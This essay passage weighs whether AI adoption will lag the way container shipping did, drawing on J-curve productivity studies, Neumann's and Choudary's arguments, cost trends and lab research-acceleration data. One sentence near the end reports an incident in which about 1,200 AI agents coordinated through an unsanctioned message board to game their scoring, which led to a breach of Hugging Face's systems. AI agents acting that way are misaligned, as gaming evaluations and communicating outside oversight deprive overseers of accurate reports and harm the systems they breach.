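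Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock prices to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. Counting the intangibles that went with computer hardware and software put American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 percent above the official level. The method works only if investors value firms roughly correctly, which is hard to count on in a boom. A J-curve is also hard to recognize from its first half, because the theory predicts flat productivity in an important technology's early years, and a disappointing technology would produce the same result.

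The container is an awkward example of a J-curve because much of the early spending went on ships, cranes and paved land, which statisticians count as investment, and tons handled per hour rose almost at once. The later change in how manufacturers handled inventory is the closest match.

### Neumann on who gets the money

In "AI Will Not Make You Rich", the September 2025 Colossus essay that dates the fall in sea freight costs to about 1980, Neumann grants that AI may create a great deal of value and asks who will end up with it. He answers by comparing the microprocessor, which made thousands of founders and investors rich, with the container, which made almost nobody rich.

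Neumann argues that the microprocessor differed from the container because it came as a surprise. Intel designed it in 1971 to avoid building calculator chips from scratch each time. Hobbyists turned it into the personal computer, and for years hardly anyone else cared. *The New York Times* mentioned personal computers only four times in 1976, the year Apple was founded. IBM did not enter the market until 1981, and Neumann thinks Apple would not have survived if IBM had entered in 1979. Startups had time to establish themselves because big companies did not understand what the startups were doing.

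Colossus compares seven steps in the evolution of the container business with their counterparts in AI, and Neumann judges that the first four are already under way in AI. In the essay's account, everyone could see the container's potential, but the obstacles were formidable. Once McLean, a lone pioneer, had shown around 1965 that they might be overcome, every large shipping line entered the business. Then came more ships than the cargo could fill, a rate war, thin profits, and consolidation into a few large lines and cartels. Meanwhile, ever bigger ships and terminals raised the cost of staying in the business. Customers ended up with cheap freight.

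McLean sold Sea-Land to the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds in January 1969. The shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig had invested $8.5 million in Sea-Land's parent company in 1965 at $8.50 a share, and he sold in 1969 at $50 a share. Neumann finds it hard to name anyone else who got rich from containerization itself, but acknowledges that shipbuilders and port contractors did well for a time and that Maersk and Evergreen later became very large.

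The companies that used cheap, predictable shipping did better. IKEA was a provincial Scandinavian firm in 1972 and the world's largest furniture retailer by 2008, and its flat-packed furniture was well suited to containers. Walmart held less inventory because shipping had become more reliable. But not every customer did well. Sears bought the same cheaper goods without changing how it did business, and declined. Furniture makers in North Carolina tried to keep up with IKEA by importing pieces from China, and their suppliers eventually replaced them.

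Neumann expects AI to follow the same course and consumers to gain the most. High development costs and strong competition will leave only a few model companies, owned by the largest technology firms. Those firms will take the profits of businesses that build on their models, by raising prices or by offering the same services themselves. Chipmakers may fare like the shipyards, which prospered from 1965 until orders collapsed after about 1973. Neumann would rather invest in firms that use AI to sell health care, education or professional services cheaply and in volume, but expects only modest gains even there. If AI added 7 percent to world output over ten years, and all of that gain went to a third of the economy, that third would grow by about 21 percent, or only 2 percent a year.

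The lag in this account is for investors. Neumann writes that there will be "a long lag between technology trigger and the best investments", since good businesses appear only after people have worked out what to do with the savings. This is compatible with very fast adoption, and the argument about surprise depends on the large companies moving fast. In the description of the *Odd Lots* podcast episode *Jerry Neumann on the Problem With Investing in AI Right Now*, the real winners are new businesses that came later. That fits Costco, which began in the early 1980s, better than IKEA or Walmart, which were already trading.

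The historical evidence supports the claim about profits better than the claim about customers. Overcapacity did wipe out many shipping lines' earnings. But a list of successful retailers doesn't show how the gains were divided, or how much of IKEA's and Walmart's success came from the container rather than from other things they did well. Dockworkers, who hardly appear in the essay, took a substantial share of the gains for years before freight got cheaper.

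When applied to AI, the weakest part of the argument is the idea that there will be no more surprises. Neumann says AI could still begin a new wave of startups if experiments became cheap and needed nobody's permission, and his threshold is being able to train a model on a laptop. Outsiders can already download and modify capable models. That is well short of his threshold, but well beyond anything a small company could do with a containership in 1968.

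### Choudary on coordination

In *Reshuffle*, a book about AI and knowledge work, Choudary (2025) focuses more on what AI is than on who profits from it. The publisher sums up the book's thesis by describing AI "not as a smarter brain, but as a better glue". Coordination costs are what people spend on finding one another, agreeing on terms, passing on information, and checking that the other side has done its part. Towson, in *4 GenAI Lessons from Choudary's Book Reshuffle*, notes that the economist Ronald Coase used such costs to explain why firms exist. When dealing with outsiders is expensive, a company does the work itself.

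In an interview, CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, Choudary tells the container's story in three stages. First, cranes replaced dockworkers, and people took that for the whole effect. Next, trucks, trains and ships adopted a common standard, so goods could travel reliably from end to end. Finally, manufacturing changed. Manufacturers had made their own parts or kept suppliers nearby because they could not count on deliveries. Once deliveries became reliable, suppliers could be anywhere, and jobs and whole countries rose or fell according to their place in the new supply chains. In a passage from his book that onlydeadfish quotes, Choudary attributes all this to "one solved coordination problem unlocking the next layer of opportunity" rather than to steady compounding growth.

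Choudary argues that companies organized their office work around slow, expensive expert labor, just as manufacturers had organized theirs around unreliable shipping. His example is translating a document, which is now quick and nearly free. He compares a company that only uses AI to speed up its existing tasks to a port that bought a crane and changed nothing else. Such a company may even end up worse off. In CXOTalk's summary of the argument, a marketing department using AI works faster than the sales team can keep up with, so work piles up at the handoff between them.

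This accepts the first premise of the lag argument, and Choudary adds that AI is "massively underutilized" even at its present level. But the advice that follows is to plan about a year ahead, because things change too fast for a five-year plan.

Choudary expects AI to spread quickly because, unlike the container, it does not need everyone to use a common format. In Towson's account, earlier technologies could coordinate strangers only if they all used the same format. Either the parties agreed on one, as they did with containers, or a powerful buyer such as Walmart imposed it, or a platform such as Airbnb required it. Generative AI can read emails, watch videos and listen to meetings, then put what it finds into whatever form the next person needs. Towson gives the example of an office building project, where architects, builders, electricians and sales staff all keep records in their own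 way. An AI system could, in theory, turn those records into a shared picture of the project without anyone changing software. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *AI's Big Payoff Is Coordination, Not Automation*, Choudary (2026) makes the related argument that AI can sharply reduce the "translation" costs that keep teams, tools and data apart.

If that is right, AI would hardly need the standard-setting that took ISO and the ship lines more than a decade, and the second premise would lose one of its best illustrations. That would be odd for an argument that begins with the container, whose success owed so much to a shared standard. Manuscrypts' *Reshuffle* (2026), a reader's notes on the book, records the strongest form of the claim, that AI "eliminates the need for shared standards".

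That goes too far, because much of what held the container back was not a problem of mismatched formats. Choudary treats agreement on a standard as the event that allowed everything else to happen, but the Atlantic trade took off while most American-owned containers were still odd sizes. The same notes describe a case from the book in which the YouTube star MrBeast built a burger chain from existing services for taking orders, cooking and delivery. The services connected without trouble, but the business failed because quality control was poor and nobody took responsibility for the whole. Better translation would not have helped at Tilbury either, where the dockworkers understood what a container was and refused to handle it.

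## Does AI depend on the same kinds of slow change?

Container shipping is a poor analogy for AI adoption in work that people do by themselves, such as drafting a letter or translating a page. A container was of little use to anyone acting alone, but one person can start using an AI model in an afternoon without consulting anybody.

But much paid work moves from one person to another. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls a task technically difficult if it is hard even for someone who has all the necessary information and the authority to act. A task is organizationally difficult if other people hold the information or have to approve the result. Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification can be very hard technically but simple organizationally, while some routine personnel work is technically simple but very hard organizationally.

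### A personnel task after a merger

Barres and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who, after two companies merge, has to settle the service dates of a group of staff, which are the dates from which an employer counts their years of employment. The calculation may be trivial, but the inputs could be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources may conflict, and some information may be confidential.

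Suppose the job takes ten working days. The employee spends two days reading documents and working out dates, then five days getting answers from the consultant, the administrator and a former employee, one after another. A manager takes another three days to decide whether the handbook or the merger agreement applies where they conflict. An AI model that reads and calculates in minutes would remove almost all the technical work but shorten the job by only about 20 percent, to eight days.

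An AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions, could write to all three outsiders at once. If the slowest of them replies in two days and the manager then takes three to decide, the whole job takes five days. The manager's decision is now the longest step. A better model would not shorten it, because even if the agent recommended an answer on the first morning, it would have no authority to commit the company to it.

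The company could instead adopt a rule that the merger agreement always prevails, and let the agent apply it. The job would then take two days. But the legal and benefits departments would have to accept the rule, and someone would have to take responsibility if an employee's pension was wrong. This is the kind of complementary change that ports and unions had to make, but it is much smaller, and one firm can make it alone, perhaps in weeks.

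It is hard to tell from test scores how well AI agents cope with such conditions. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Only 118 claimed to cover any organizational feature of work, and almost none covered working with colleagues. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, a company with a business interest in new benchmarks, but the count is easy to check. Since it shows only that benchmarks rarely measure these conditions, it is compatible with either a long lag or a short one.

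Part of the present delay in adopting AI comes from the models themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 the research group gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general capability index. Better models could remove this part of the delay without any reorganization.

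### A technology that improves as it spreads

Containers barely changed while ports were adapting to them, but AI models have been getting better and cheaper every few months. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. The price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later.

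How fast the cost of AI falls depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another. Even threefold a year is far faster than freight rates have ever fallen. Small firms can also get close to the best models without paying for them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

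A tool can improve from useless to useful before anyone redesigns a workplace. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial in which early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source software developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer models speed developers up. METR could no longer measure the gain reliably, because some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to make the work faster. Others ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than in the raw data. These results favor a short lag, at least for work that one person controls.

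Unlike a shipping container, AI can also make some of the complementary changes itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects two companies' databases, or draft a new procedure for the staff who use them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic, in which its model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

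The engineer's role is small but hard to remove, because someone has to give an agent access to the payroll system, decide what it may change there, and take responsibility for its mistakes. Cheaper models don't make those decisions easier, and more capable ones may make them harder because they can do more damage. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* describes companies as beginning to deploy AI rapidly, but it also describes a physical limit, since the supply of computing power restricts how far the industry can scale.

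### Who can refuse, and who can go around them

Few office workers can block AI the way longshoremen could close a port, but they can decline to use it. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey of 2,400 knowledge workers in which 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. In another survey of workers in 14 countries, more than 54 percent had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand.

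These numbers are weaker evidence of resistance than they seem. The two firms behind the sabotage survey have a commercial stake in AI adoption, as Lichtenberg points out. A worker who goes back to doing a job by hand may fear for the job, or may have found that the tool did it badly. Other employees use AI more than they need to. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* repeats a *Financial Times* report that Amazon staff gave an in-house agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. Counts of how many people use AI can therefore be too high or too low, and they cannot show how long the benefits will take to arrive.

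Employers bought the dock unions' consent through agreements, and the work could then change quickly. A company whose staff are quietly reluctant and use AI only superficially has nobody to make a similar deal with. AI may therefore be easier to introduce than the container was, but slower to become part of how the work is done.

Licensed professions have power closer to that of the longshoremen. Where the law requires a doctor to sign a prescription or an auditor to sign a set of accounts, even a capable AI system can only prepare the document. Transport regulation similarly delayed the last gains from container shipping. Such rules can delay AI adoption by years in some fields and have no effect in others.

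New ports often avoided the obstacles to container shipping. Felixstowe took business from London, and Elizabeth took it from Manhattan, without the older ports solving their problems. A new company could avoid obstacles to adopting AI in the same way. It would have no conflicting handbooks to reconcile, and it could set from the start which decisions its agents may make. It would also need far less money than a new port, since it could rent a model and pay only for what it used.

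The new company would still need licenses in a regulated field, and many of its customers would be older companies that need approvals of their own. There is little evidence so far that new companies of this kind are displacing established ones. In June, the analyst Jim Covello argued in Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that corporate buyers of AI had yet to show returns on their spending. If the container is a guide, poor returns at established firms are little help in predicting how soon new ones will overtake them, since New York City was still investing in conventional piers when the traffic left.

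### What the productivity figures can show

Economists at Goldman Sachs reported in March 2026 that they still found no meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption across the whole economy. In two uses, however, companies reported a median gain of about 30 percent, according to Fortune's *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*. The economy-wide result does little to show whether AI is in the early part of a J-curve, is a disappointing technology, or has a short lag that has only just begun, because all three would look the same at this stage. The 30 percent figure is more informative, but it comes from companies' own reports on the uses where AI works best.

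In July, Goldman's Elsie Peng compared American industries over time to estimate how long investment in computers and communications equipment took to raise productivity. Lichtenberg reports that Peng found a modest drag on productivity for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve.

Lichtenberg applies these intervals to AI, starting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and projects a payoff in about 2030 at the earliest and a peak in about 2034. This treats 2022 as the equivalent of 1981, when the personal computer went on sale. The same intervals would put the computer's peak in 1993, but by Lichtenberg's own account productivity stayed flat until the late 1990s. Peng's intervals more likely start when an industry invested, not when the product appeared. If so, the payoff date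 for AI will differ by industry. An industry that began to spend heavily on AI in 2025 would see clear gains in about 2033, if AI behaved like computers.

Whether AI will be delayed as computers were depends on what caused that delay, and Peng names three causes. Semiconductors and telecom equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s. Many applications, above all the internet, were worth little until a large number of people used them. And firms had to reorganize, which Peng considers the biggest bottleneck. High prices are a much smaller obstacle for AI, because the cost of a given level of performance is falling fast. A user can also benefit from a model even if nobody else has one. Reorganization is therefore the main reason to expect a long lag.

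The evidence on this point favors a long lag. Goldman estimates that each dollar of computer and communications hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment, such as software, data systems and reorganized work. Spending on reorganization did not rise sharply until the mid-1990s, and the industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning work, not the earliest adopters. Hardware spending on AI is rising faster than it did for computers at the same stage, while investment in reorganizing work appears to be rising more slowly.

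A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026, and Semafor puts spending on data centers and other infrastructure at about $700 billion. That is roughly 40 cents of intangible investment for each dollar of hardware. This ratio isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because cloud companies now buy most of the hardware and rent it to the firms that reorganize.

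Effects on jobs may appear before effects on productivity. Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, tracks 4.6 million workers with the payroll company ADP. Lichtenberg reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4 percent a year in these data. If AI is the cause, employers quickly began to change whom they hire, within about four years of ChatGPT's launch. But employers can cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do, so the decline is weak evidence of when AI will raise productivity.

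### Inside the laboratories

AI laboratories control most of what has to change, as the American military did when it adopted containers in Vietnam. They build the models, employ enthusiastic users, and can change their own procedures without asking anyone. If organizational obstacles are what holds AI back, the gains should appear in these laboratories first.

Adoption in the AI laboratories has been fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks that staff had delegated to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves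 models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

OpenAI's researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing better. A higher success rate also doesn't show how much sooner a project finishes. It is more like the tons handled per hour on the dock than the time a shipment takes from door to door. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* covers earlier company figures showing that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Available computing power had also grown substantially, so it was unclear how much of the increase came from agents. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

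Google DeepMind's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), reached a more cautious conclusion. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the laboratory's AI research and development, although AI was automating some components. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

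The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can both be true, since AI might contribute a lot to progress that is no faster than before. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers because, unlike the interview, it rests on measurements, though things may have changed since.

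The strongest sign of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

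Even so, a near doubling within a year is evidence of a short lag for organizations that control all of their own work, but it doesn't show that a hospital or an insurance company could do the same. Google DeepMind's result also suggests that a laboratory can use AI heavily and still be limited by how fast people work.

The laboratories also matter because an AI model can have large effects before the public can use it, whereas a container had no effect on the economy until somebody shipped goods in it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results by an internal model, which no other organization had to adopt for it to produce them. Harm can spread in the same way. Barres and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game how they were scored, which led to a breach of the systems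 of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If AI does speed up its own development, firms elsewhere will get better models sooner, including models better at reorganizing work.

People still have to check and test the results that AI produces, and that work is slower. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them, because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came in a formal version that a computer can check, but most sciences have no equivalent. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.
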